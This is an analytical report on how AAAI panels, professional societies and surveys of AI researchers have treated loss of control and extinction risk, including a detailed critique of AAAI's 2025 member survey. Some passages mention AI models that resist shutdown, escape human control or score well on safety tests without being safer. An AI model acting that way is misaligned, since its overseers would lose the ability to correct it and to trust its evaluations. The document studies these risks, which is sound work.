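Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which differs sharply in tone from Conitzer and Russell's chapter. Brooks wrote that hype by definition goes beyond reality, so every hype bubble eventually bursts. He argued that AI had been through several such bubbles since 1956 and was in another. He also argued that generative AI was perhaps most people's first encounter with AI, and that they had no way to judge what others told them about it.

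He borrowed a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, almost any general statement about vehicles would be false for most of them. People use "AI" just as loosely, so they can easily take something true of one system and wrongly apply it to all of them.

Brooks's best example of the damage is self-driving trucks. Social scientists studied how to help drivers who were expected to lose their jobs, relying on wildly optimistic forecasts of when the trucks would arrive. He also cited the business research company Gartner, which tracks how excitement about new technologies rises to a peak, collapses into disillusionment and then recovers as people find practical uses. In November 2024, Gartner judged that excitement about generative AI had just passed its peak.

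Brooks's chapter mentions loss of control only once, citing a study of thirty years of press coverage that found growing worry about it. Brooks did not say whether the worry was justified. He complained that many public statements by people "quite new to the field" were out of line with reality, and that researchers with decades of experience were struggling to remain honest brokers.

That complaint resembles the 2009 panel's remark about non-experts and has the same weakness. Many newcomers have exaggerated what AI can do, but Russell and Bengio are not newcomers. Gartner's curve does not help assess the danger either, because it describes people's expectations. Investors could lose enthusiasm for AI while the systems continued to improve.

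Brooks and the two chairs of the safety chapter, Conitzer and Russell, drew opposite lessons from the same history of broken promises. Brooks wanted experienced researchers to speak up against inflated claims, while Conitzer and Russell thought the fear of making such claims had kept researchers from discussing real dangers. The record supports both views, since AI researchers were too hopeful about trucks but also, as Selman admitted, slow to see what deep learning would do. They should therefore be wary of confident forecasts in either direction.

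The survey questions for Brooks's chapter included the idea of a public repository of predictions about AI, which researchers would regularly check against events. The repository could help settle such disagreements. Brooks could use it to show how often enthusiasts are wrong, and Conitzer and Russell could use it to show how often AI does something that experts had said was far off.

### Do the chapters amount to one position?

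Other chapters also bear on loss of control, though none of the four below treats it as a subject.

| Chapter | Chairs | What bears on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos, Subbarao Kambhampati | Language models reason plausibly but without guarantees, which matter most for AI agents working on their own |
| AI agents | Virginia Dignum, Michael Wooldridge | Agents need social skills because their users' goals may conflict; safety comes up only in passing |
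| Evaluation | Karen Myers | Nobody can test such general systems exhaustively; researchers need ways to judge the safety of agents that act in the world |
| Embodied AI | Alan Mackworth | Nothing so far seems to rule out machines that match or exceed people in the physical world |

Myers's chapter supports Conitzer and Russell's. She explained that AI systems may change their behaviour after release, so earlier test results can stop being informative. She also warned about Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people target it. This is close to the King Midas problem, because a developer who trains a model to score well on a safety test may get a model that does well on the test but is not much safer.

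But the chairs used "alignment" in different senses. Myers used it for directability, which lets users control a system and modify its behaviour to suit their needs. Conitzer and Russell's sense refers to the futures that humans in general prefer. A model that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned in Myers's sense but not in theirs. Someone who read only one of the chapters could misunderstand what research the other recommends.

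The chairs also differed on how much formal proof could contribute to AI safety. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati thought that combining machine learning with formal reasoning held considerable promise, while Conitzer and Russell asked whether formal verification was hopeless. They may disagree less than this suggests, because some properties are much easier to prove than others. Existing methods can sometimes prove that slight changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, will not change a neural network's output. Proving that an AI agent will never resist shutdown is much harder, because someone would first have to define resistance precisely for every situation the agent might meet.

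The panel took no common position on catastrophic risk. The chairs broadly agreed that current AI is unreliable, that researchers need better ways to test it, and that computer scientists should work with other disciplines. Someone could accept all of that and still put the chance of extinction at zero. The chapters on safety and hype are compatible, since companies can oversell current AI even if future AI becomes dangerous, but they focus on different problems, and the panel did not say which was more urgent.

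Later events did little to bring the two sides together. On 12 December 2025, AIhub posted the first in a series of video discussions of the report's chapters, in which Hoos, Horvitz and Russell discussed the development of AGI. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the second, on perception and reality, with Brooks, Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus of New York University, a guest from outside the panel. Rossi moderated both discussions. No speaker took part in both, so Russell and Brooks, whose disagreement would have been the most useful to hear, did not appear together in either.

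The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which promotes computing research in the United States, was clearer than AAAI about whose views it was presenting in a related report, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (July 2025). A CCC task force held roundtables with AAAI Fellows, whom the association honours for their contributions to AI, during and shortly after AAAI's conference in February and March 2025. It also met other AI researchers throughout March. CCC presents the work as a complement to AAAI's panel. The report states that its ideas were influenced by the roundtables but belong to its authors, not to the people consulted. The Fellows therefore cannot be counted as supporters of CCC's conclusions. A similar statement from AAAI would have removed the ambiguity in its own disclaimer.

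Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed its headline finding to a panel of "hundreds" of researchers, apparently confusing the report's 24-member panel with the 475 survey respondents. Fortune (2025) cited the survey to support academics who doubted that human-level AI was close. Gizmodo, TechSpot and The Decoder all led with doubts about the route to AGI rather than Conitzer and Russell's warning that adequate safeguards did not exist.

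## What the 2025 AAAI member survey shows

The doubts about AGI that dominated the news coverage came from a survey AAAI ran for its 2025 panel. The survey is the closest thing to a record of what ordinary AAAI members think, but it contains little about catastrophic risk. Only about 160 people seem to have answered the questions on ethics and safety, and AAAI's summary has no figure for extinction or loss of control.

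### Who answered

Rossi wrote that the panel wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community". Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the report should include as much of the community as possible, "not just the smaller cadre of experts". The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

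Rossi did not say how many people AAAI invited. AAAI's *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), filed with the US government in the same month as the report, puts the association's membership at over 8,000. If AAAI invited every member and nobody else, about 6% replied.

That is low but normal for the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sent emails in June 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses, or about 4%. (Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.) A low response rate is a limited problem if the people who reply think much like the people who don't.

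The bigger problem with the AAAI survey is that respondents then chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. Alan Mackworth warns in his chapter on embodied AI that its respondents selected themselves. Conitzer and Russell give no such warning in their chapter on ethics and safety, where it is needed just as much.

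### The answers on ethics and safety

The ethics chapter doesn't give the number of people who answered its questions, but its percentages imply about 160, or a third of the 475. Ten of the twelve percentages in the summary fit a total of 160. For example, 55.63% is 89 people, 49.38% is 79, and 71.88% is 115. The other two, 57.86% and 85.5%, fit 92 and 136 people out of 159, as they would if one person had skipped those questions. The same arithmetic gives 167 people for most of the questions on AI agents.

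| Answer | Share | Probable number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety needs multidisciplinary approaches | 85.5% | 136 |
| Joint conferences would help researchers collaborate | 76.25% | 122 |
| Misinformation is a pressing ethical challenge | 75% | 120 |
| Education is a key strategy for safety | 74.38% | 119 |
| Technical research is a key strategy for safety | 71.88% | 115 |
| Ethics and safety are relevant or very relevant to my research | 67.5% | 108 |
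| Multidisciplinary education would help researchers collaborate | 64.38% | 103 |
| Regulation is a key strategy for safety | 60.62% | 97 |
| Privacy is a pressing ethical challenge | 58.75% | 94 |
| AI ethics research lacks resources | 57.86% | 92 |
| The short-term and long-term communities should coordinate better | 55.63% | 89 |
| Responsibility is a pressing ethical challenge | 49.38% | 79 |

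AAAI reported that "most" respondents (55.6%) wanted better coordination between people who work on short-term ethical concerns and people who work on long-term ones. If the 160 respondents had been a random sample of AAAI's members, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.556 and n = 160, the margin is about 8 points. The true share of members could then be between 48% and 63%, so it might not be a majority. The 75% for misinformation would have a margin of 7 points, which still leaves it well above half.

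But the 160 were not a random sample, and the formula can't correct for that. Two-thirds said ethics and safety were relevant to their own research. AAAI saw this as "broad recognition" that these concerns are fundamental to AI, but a simpler explanation is that people are more likely to choose questions about subjects they work on. The 108 people who called the subject relevant make up 23% of the whole sample, and the 89 who wanted better coordination are about 1% of AAAI's membership.

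It's hard to say which way this biases the results on long-term risk. The topic would have attracted people who worry about losing control of AI, but also people who study discrimination or privacy and regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

The written comments were just as mixed. Some respondents wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards, while others thought AI ethics was too vague and politically influenced to achieve much. One teacher complained that students "graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

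The chapter on evaluation also has results that bear on safety. In it, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour was impeding AI research, and 58% thought organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without more compelling ways to evaluate it. Myers thought the two answers together showed a concern that people were rushing AI applications into use. The answers give little support for this reading, because only about 17% disagreed that organisations would be reluctant.

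Asked about AI agents, 59.88% of respondents chose "misalignment" as a challenge for systems in which several language models work together. The option referred to a mismatch between what language models know in general and what a particular system needs, not to machines with the wrong goals.

### Extinction and loss of control

None of the published answers on ethics and safety is about extinction or loss of control. If AAAI offered loss of control as an ethical challenge, it was not among the top three. The summary mentions the long term only once, when it contrasts ethical concerns with "long-term speculative research". If respondents also saw the word "speculative", it may have put some of them off.

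AAAI may have asked about an AI catastrophe without publishing a figure, because each chapter only briefly summarizes its answers. Without that figure, nobody can cite the survey as evidence that AAAI's members either fear a catastrophe or dismiss one.

Some of the questions on AGI were more relevant to long-term risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing AGI, which 23% preferred. The first option is very easy to choose, whether someone fears human extinction or only worries about chatbots making things up, and people who choose it may disagree completely about which risks are acceptable. The 77% is therefore better evidence of limited enthusiasm for AGI as a goal than of concern about catastrophe.

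According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 82% of respondents thought that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned, to reduce global risks and ethical concerns. The Decoder reported the same figure as support for public *control*, a weaker demand because a government can regulate a company without owning what it makes.

Either version goes well beyond what AAAI asked for in its March 2025 filing. AAAI wanted more money for the US government's AI Safety Institute, a 10% annual increase in the institute's staff, and encouragement for open-source releases. The filing did not mention public ownership or the survey.

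Seventy percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. This was a tougher proposal than the pause letter's six-month halt. Nobody knows when or whether such mechanisms will exist, so the halt could have lasted indefinitely. Notably, 30% didn't oppose it, though some of them may have been undecided.

A respondent could oppose a halt and still think the danger is serious. They might have agreed with BCS that unscrupulous developers would carry on in secret, or have thought that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. The Decoder concluded that researchers "strongly favor continuing development", which is true of the answers but leaves out how fast they want to go. Many evidently want development to continue, but not as quickly as possible. In what is very probably an early report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, Tech Brew (2025)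 said that four in ten researchers disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing down is much milder than the halt AAAI's survey asked about, and different people answered the two surveys, so the results don't show how many researchers changed their minds.

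### What the 76% means

The most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers on reasoning suggest one cause of this doubt, as 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned by a neural network.

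A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think AI is dangerous. For example, she might give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI and therefore tick "unlikely". If she also thinks AGI would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, she puts the chance of catastrophe by this route at 2%. Few people would call that negligible for harm on the scale of a civilisation, and it leaves out every other route, including AGI built by a new method and the misuse of weaker systems.

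Many researchers seem to expect another route to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys reached different people and neither result depends on a shared definition of AGI. Still, someone can consistently believe that AGI is coming and that larger versions of 2025's systems won't achieve it.

The answers are also getting old. AAAI collected them sometime between mid-2024 and early 2025. AI systems improved very quickly through 2025 and 2026, and by December 2026 they could often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the time of the survey, many people wrongly thought progress was slowing, and TechSpot wrote in its story about the survey that the best models had "plateaued".

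AI researchers had already brought many of their forecasts forward before AAAI's survey. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. For all but six, the researchers expected the odds to reach 50% within ten years. Of the 32 tasks also included in a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the expected date moved one year earlier on average.

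The rapid progress since AAAI's survey doesn't refute the 76%, because people still disagree about whether anyone has built AGI or is about to. Whether the respondents were right also depends on what "current approaches" covers. Since the survey, AI companies have trained larger models, but they have also changed how they train them and let them work for longer on each problem. If that counts as scaling, the respondents probably underestimated scaling. If it doesn't, they may have been right that something more was needed, but it arrived within months. Either way, the 76% is little reason to think that there is plenty of time.

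### Surveys that asked about extinction

Grace and colleagues, several of whom work at the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts, provide the best available evidence on the question missing from AAAI's published results. They surveyed people who had recently published at one of six leading venues, including AAAI's own conference, and found similar opinions in the newly added venues and the two they had surveyed before. The people surveyed were not necessarily AAAI members, but the two groups must overlap a good deal.

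Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had doubted. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median estimate was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of first outperforming them at every task.

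O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of Grace and colleagues' survey undermines its findings. They object that it treats AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and varied the researchers' opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

This objection is partly right, because the forecasts depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116. The two events should be nearly the same, so anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date should also quote 2116. The forecast for the first milestone also depended on whether people were asked to give a year for a fixed probability,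 which produced an estimate of 17 years, or a probability for a fixed year, which produced 34.

But readers know about these effects because Grace and colleagues gave different wordings to random groups and published the differences. They also wrote that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. They asked about other dangers too, and more than half of respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

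The question's wording affected answers about extinction less than critics might expect. Even with the wording that produced the lowest figure, 38% of respondents gave extinction a 10% chance or higher. These numbers are decent evidence that a large minority of researchers didn't regard extinction from AI as absurd, but they are poor forecasts of whether it will happen.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The team concluded that the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy doesn't reflect what most AI researchers think.

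The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how the answers were sorted. The survey had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%. The true total is a little lower, since one answer could go into as many as three categories, and some respondents may have had milder problems in mind. It would still be reasonable to say that around one researcher in ten was most worried about something close to loss of control.

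This question measures priorities, while the one from Grace and colleagues measures probabilities. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as a priority, because it is already happening or because she can do something about it. The two results are compatible, but people on each side of the argument tend to quote only one.

The same caution applies to O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, since someone who thinks both are enormous could agree. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their combined views of risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, and 9.5% were sceptical. High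 risk here needn't mean catastrophe, but the results suggest that experts who are enthusiastic about AI are often seriously worried about it too.

Ellison told Association Adviser in May 2026 that the panel's report "is not finished" and that AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months. That may give AAAI a chance to run another survey, in which it could ask every respondent how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much priority the danger deserves, and publish the number of people who answered each question.

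## Did the societies move with their eminent members?

The societies' documents and their members' signatures go back further than AAAI's 2025 survey, which measured opinion only once and so can't show whether it has shifted. Since 2009, several eminent AAAI members have signed much stronger warnings than the one they helped produce that year. The societies' own positions have changed less, and none of their main official statements mentions loss of control.

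### Ten documents compared

| Document | Loss of control | Likelihood of catastrophe | Main requests | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI panel's interim report (2009) | Yes | Overall scepticism, no figure | Research on verification; reassurance for the public | The panel's chairs |
| Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) | Yes | Perhaps very small and remote, no figure | Research on loss of control | A serving and a past AAAI president, in their own names |
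| IEEE draft chapter on superintelligence (2016) | In substance | Good outcome not guaranteed, no figure | Systems that accept correction; safe testing; review boards | IEEE volunteers |
| ACM code of ethics (2018) | No | None | Frequent reassessment of unpredictable systems, or no release | Official, for every member |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition (2019) | No | None | Transparency, competence, limits on delegation to machines | IEEE volunteers |
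| AAAI leaders' letter (April 2023) | No | None | Research, access to models, rules for applications | Nineteen signatories |
| ACM principles for generative AI (mid-2023) | No | "Catastrophic harm" possible, no figure | Strict conditions on high-risk systems | Official, from ACM's Technology Policy Council |
| BCS letter (July 2023) | No | Denial of any existential threat | Professional standards | Open letter that BCS published |
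| IEEE-USA position (November 2023) | No | None; loss of life is the worst harm in the text | Vetting, liability, better tests | Official, for IEEE-USA only |
| AAAI panel's safety chapter (2025) | Yes | Conflict with human objectives "very likely", no figure for catastrophe | Research, mostly in the form of questions | The panel |

Four of the ten documents deal with loss of control, and none of them is official. ACM's code, ACM's principles and IEEE-USA's position, which are official, all leave it out. This isn't very surprising, because a board needs wording that most of its members will accept, while two authors can publish whatever they believe. IEEE's rules also advise silence where no broad consensus exists. But ten documents is a small sample, and the official ones were written for other purposes. A code of ethics, for example, regulates members' conduct and doesn't usually contain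 forecasts.

The documents also don't show steadily growing concern. IEEE published the most detailed advice on keeping control of very capable AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and had dropped it by 2019. In 2023, after the pause letter had made the subject front-page news, AAAI's leaders and IEEE-USA did not mention loss of control, and BCS denied that there was an existential threat.

AAAI's two panels offer the fairest comparison. A sitting president convened each, each had 25 members including the people who ran it, and neither could commit the association to anything. Their diagnoses were very different. Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009 that the members doubted humans would lose control on a large scale. In 2025, Conitzer and Russell called machines taking control the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than people.

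The requests changed much less. Both panels wanted more research, and neither asked anyone to stop building anything. The 2025 panel dropped the advice to reassure the public but added little to replace it. That month, AAAI wrote to the US government in its own name and asked for a bigger AI Safety Institute, which someone could support without any view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What the 2009 panel members signed later

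AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 participants in the 2009 study. Seven of them also sat on the 2025 panel. Several signed one or more of these open letters and statements:

- The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. It cited AAAI's 2008–2009 panel as an earlier effort of the same kind.
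- The pause letter came out in March 2023.
- The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed in May 2023.
- A statement of October 2025 demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.
- *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 accused the AI company Anthropic of recklessness.

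The table shows the 15 participants who appear among the published names on at least one of these texts, on the AAAI leaders' letter or on the 2025 panel.

| 2009 participant | 2015 research letter | Pause letter | AAAI leaders' letter | Extinction statement | 2025 panel | Statement on Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margaret Boden | Yes | | | | | |
| Thomas Dietterich | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
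| Oren Etzioni | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| Barbara Grosz | | | Yes | | | |
| Eric Horvitz | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Alan Mackworth | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| David McAllester | | | | Yes | | |
| Sheila McIlraith | | | | Yes | | |
| Tom Mitchell | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| David Parkes | Yes | | | | | |
| Bart Selman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Peter Stone | | | | | Yes | |
| Milind Tambe | | | | | Yes | |
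| Manuela Veloso | | | Yes | | | |
| Michael Wellman | | | | Yes | | |

A blank is weak evidence that someone did not sign, because the organisers of the 2015 letter and the pause letter highlighted only their most prominent signatories, out of more than 11,000 and 27,000 people respectively. A "Yes" is much more reliable, at least for the extinction statement, because the Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

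The table leaves out the superintelligence statement. The statement's best-known scientific signatories, Russell, Hinton and Bengio, were not on the 2009 panel, but some panel members may be among the more than 134,000 people who signed it.

At least six of the 25 panel members signed the extinction statement, including both co-chairs and McAllester, who led the subgroup on control. The panel had met partly to respond to forecasts by Ray Kurzweil, who also signed.

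At least six of the 2025 panel's 25 members also signed it. Three of them, Horvitz, Mackworth and Selman, sat on both panels, and the other three were Conitzer, Russell and Holger Hoos. By this rough measure, the two groups were about equally worried in May 2023, so the change in members alone does not explain well why the two reports differ.

The 2015 letter is a worse measure of worry, because someone could sign it to get more research on software bugs. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, shows that Dietterich had signed by 11 January 2015. Two weeks later he and Horvitz published the article describing AI doomsday scenarios as closer to science fiction than to fact. The two positions are consistent, because the letter only asked for research and the article asked for it too.

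### Bart Selman

Selman appears in more columns of the table than any other participant. He wrote the interim report with Horvitz, said about five years later that progress was accelerating, and signed the research letter in 2015.

Bart Selman signed the pause letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute listed him third, after Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and ahead of Elon Musk, and identified him as a past president of AAAI. He signed the AAAI leaders' letter days later and the extinction statement in May, and later joined AAAI's 2025 panel.

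He explained his concern in *Bart Selman*, a short Future of Life Institute profile. He wrote that AI capabilities are increasing rapidly and "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI", so researchers need to guard against potential existential risks. His related work is on the safety and interpretability of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards.

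Selman seems to have really changed his mind, and for a good reason. Slow progress was one of the main grounds for calm in 2009, and he stopped believing that progress was slow. He also came to see uncertainty about AI's future as a reason for precautions, whereas the 2009 panel had wanted to reassure people because the danger was remote. But the interim report, which he helped write, gave the panel's overall view, so he may always have been more worried than it suggests.

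The two letters Selman signed in the spring of 2023 are more revealing than the long record. The first warned of loss of control, and the AAAI letter, which came days later, didn't mention it. Selman almost certainly hadn't changed his mind in between. The letters are compatible, since a person can want both a pause on a few giant models and more money for university research. But someone who read only the AAAI letter wouldn't know that one of its signatories had just called for a moratorium.

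Horvitz and Mackworth also signed both the AAAI leaders' letter in April and the extinction statement in May. There was a good deal of alarming news in the eight weeks between them, but Horvitz had been studying GPT-4 since the previous August and probably already knew what it could do. So at least three of the nineteen leaders thought, or were about to say, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the April letter doesn't mention extinction.

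### Members who stayed sceptical

Dietterich was also on the 2009 panel, and his view has changed much less. Early in 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey by Grace and colleagues. He read the questions and declined, saying that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

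He objected mainly that some questions required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were carefully analysing the risk. He wanted funders to pay for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit. He and Horvitz had asked for much the same in 2015.

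The objection has some merit, since a probability that a researcher comes up with in half a minute isn't a risk analysis. But a careful analysis would also have to consider what happens if someone builds such a machine, and a question that begins with "assume" is a normal way to ask about that. If many sceptics refused as Dietterich did, the survey also makes researchers look more worried than they are.

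In November 2026 Dietterich signed a statement criticising Anthropic, which complicates his reputation as a sceptic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" but is racing to build it first. Dietterich is listed as a former president of AAAI, and he is the only one of the 25 whose name appears on the statement's website. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000 six days later.

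Dietterich's signature doesn't show whether he has changed his mind, because the statement attributes the warning about control to Anthropic and a signatory doesn't have to share it. The other signatories disagree widely about the danger. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Dietterich may have signed because he distrusts a company that profits from a reputation for safety. If so, it is odd that he joined an effort led by the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement he compared to a fundraising letter in 2023.

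Still, the statement calls Anthropic's conduct "reckless", which makes little sense if what Anthropic is trying to build is impossible. In 2015 Dietterich doubted that runaway self-improvement could happen. His signature is some evidence that he now takes the attempt seriously, though not that he expects a catastrophe.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, attended the Asilomar meeting in 2009. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He may put it differently now, but his name isn't in any column of the table. Ng was closer to the advance in deep learning than Selman was, and it evidently didn't alarm him at the time.

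### Did members change their minds?

If a change of mind explains the difference between AAAI's two reports, the same people should be on record as sceptical first and worried later. Selman fits this pattern, and Horvitz fits it fairly well. Horvitz reported the panel's doubts in 2009, asked more open questions about loss of control in 2014, and signed the extinction statement in 2023.

McAllester already expected the singularity in 2009, so his signature in 2023 didn't mark a change of mind. The interim report doesn't give the individual opinions of Mackworth, McIlraith and Wellman, so their signatures can't be compared with their earlier views.

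Signing the extinction statement also does not imply thinking extinction likely. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and plenty of people want governments to work on preventing nuclear war without expecting one. A member could have kept the same low estimate of the risk from 2009 to 2023 and signed anyway. There is therefore good evidence of a change of view for two people out of 25, and weaker evidence for a few others.

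### Did different authors make the difference?

If the choice of authors mattered most, each text should match what its authors already thought. The 2025 report fits this prediction very well. Conitzer and Russell, who wrote its safety chapter, were not on the 2009 panel. Both had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement before writing the chapter, and Russell's name was first on the 2015 research letter.

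The people who wrote the 2009 interim report would probably not have written the same thing in 2025, given what Horvitz and three colleagues wrote about catastrophic outcomes in 2024. A safety chapter by Horvitz would probably have been milder than Conitzer and Russell's, but it would still have differed greatly from the interim report.

The format also mattered. In 2009, two chairs summarised the views of 25 people and left out McAllester's dissent. In 2025, the chairs of each chapter wrote it themselves. If the 2009 panel had worked that way, McAllester's subgroup might have produced something much closer to the 2025 chapter. If the 2025 panel had needed everybody to agree on one sentence about catastrophic risk, including Russell and Rodney Brooks, that sentence probably wouldn't have been very alarming.

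This explanation also overlaps with the previous one, because Rossi, who had signed the 2015 research letter, picked the 2025 panel. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so he was an obvious candidate for either panel. But if AAAI's leaders had come to regard his concerns as mainstream by 2024, his invitation was itself a result of changing opinion.

### Did outside events move everyone?

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI, as Bengio was also doing that spring. If their warnings, or the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, had changed the views of the whole field, the societies' official positions should have shifted in the same direction soon afterwards.

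The societies did not move with their eminent members. ACM and BCS took opposite positions that summer, ACM in its principles and BCS in its letter. IEEE's volunteers had written the text that expressed their greatest worry seven years earlier, too early for the members' shift to explain it.

The pause letter came out more than a month before Hinton resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted Selman to sign it. Bengio's name was first on that letter, so he and Selman were warning the public at the same time. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2015 research letter, alongside eight of the 2009 participants.

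The extinction statement did come after Hinton's departure, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that it attracted many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. Hinton may have encouraged some of them. But the statement was also only 22 words long and did not ask anyone to stop work. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, an objection that did not apply to the extinction statement.

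AI progress is a better candidate explanation than any one announcement. It fits Selman's account and would explain why nobody on the 2025 panel repeated the remark about disappointing progress. It can't be the full explanation, because Ng and Dietterich saw the same progress and drew other conclusions.

### Did individuals move without their institutions?

If this explanation is right, many members should have signed public statements on AI risk while their societies' official texts left the subject out. This is mostly what happened, both at AAAI and at other societies. Moshe Vardi signed the 2015 research letter while he was editor-in-chief of ACM's main magazine, and later signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Richard Tong, chair of IEEE's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, and Nell Watson of the IEEE Standards Association also signed the extinction statement.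 ACM's code and IEEE-USA's position contain nothing comparable to these statements.

Russell is the clearest case of a member who, like Selman in 2023, supported more under his own name than he wrote or signed with AAAI. The safety chapter he wrote with Conitzer for AAAI in March 2025 recommended no restriction on development. In October he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and he is listed third on the call's front page, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, he played down the word "prohibition", describing the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Requiring such measures is still a firmer demand than anything in the AAAI chapter.

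The institutions did move. ACM's council went further in 2023 than ACM had before. AAAI has changed mainly in what it is willing to publish. By 2015 it had a committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues, which Rossi co-chaired, and its magazine printed the research letter that year. The editor pointed out in that version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that many AAAI Fellows had signed the letter.

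However, the magazine ran the text in its letters section, and a letter to the editor commits only its signatories. The catalogue entry, *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), credits ten authors, who are the first ten people on the list of prominent signatories. Ten years later, AAAI published a chapter by Russell in a report under its own name, though apparently without a vote on what he wrote.

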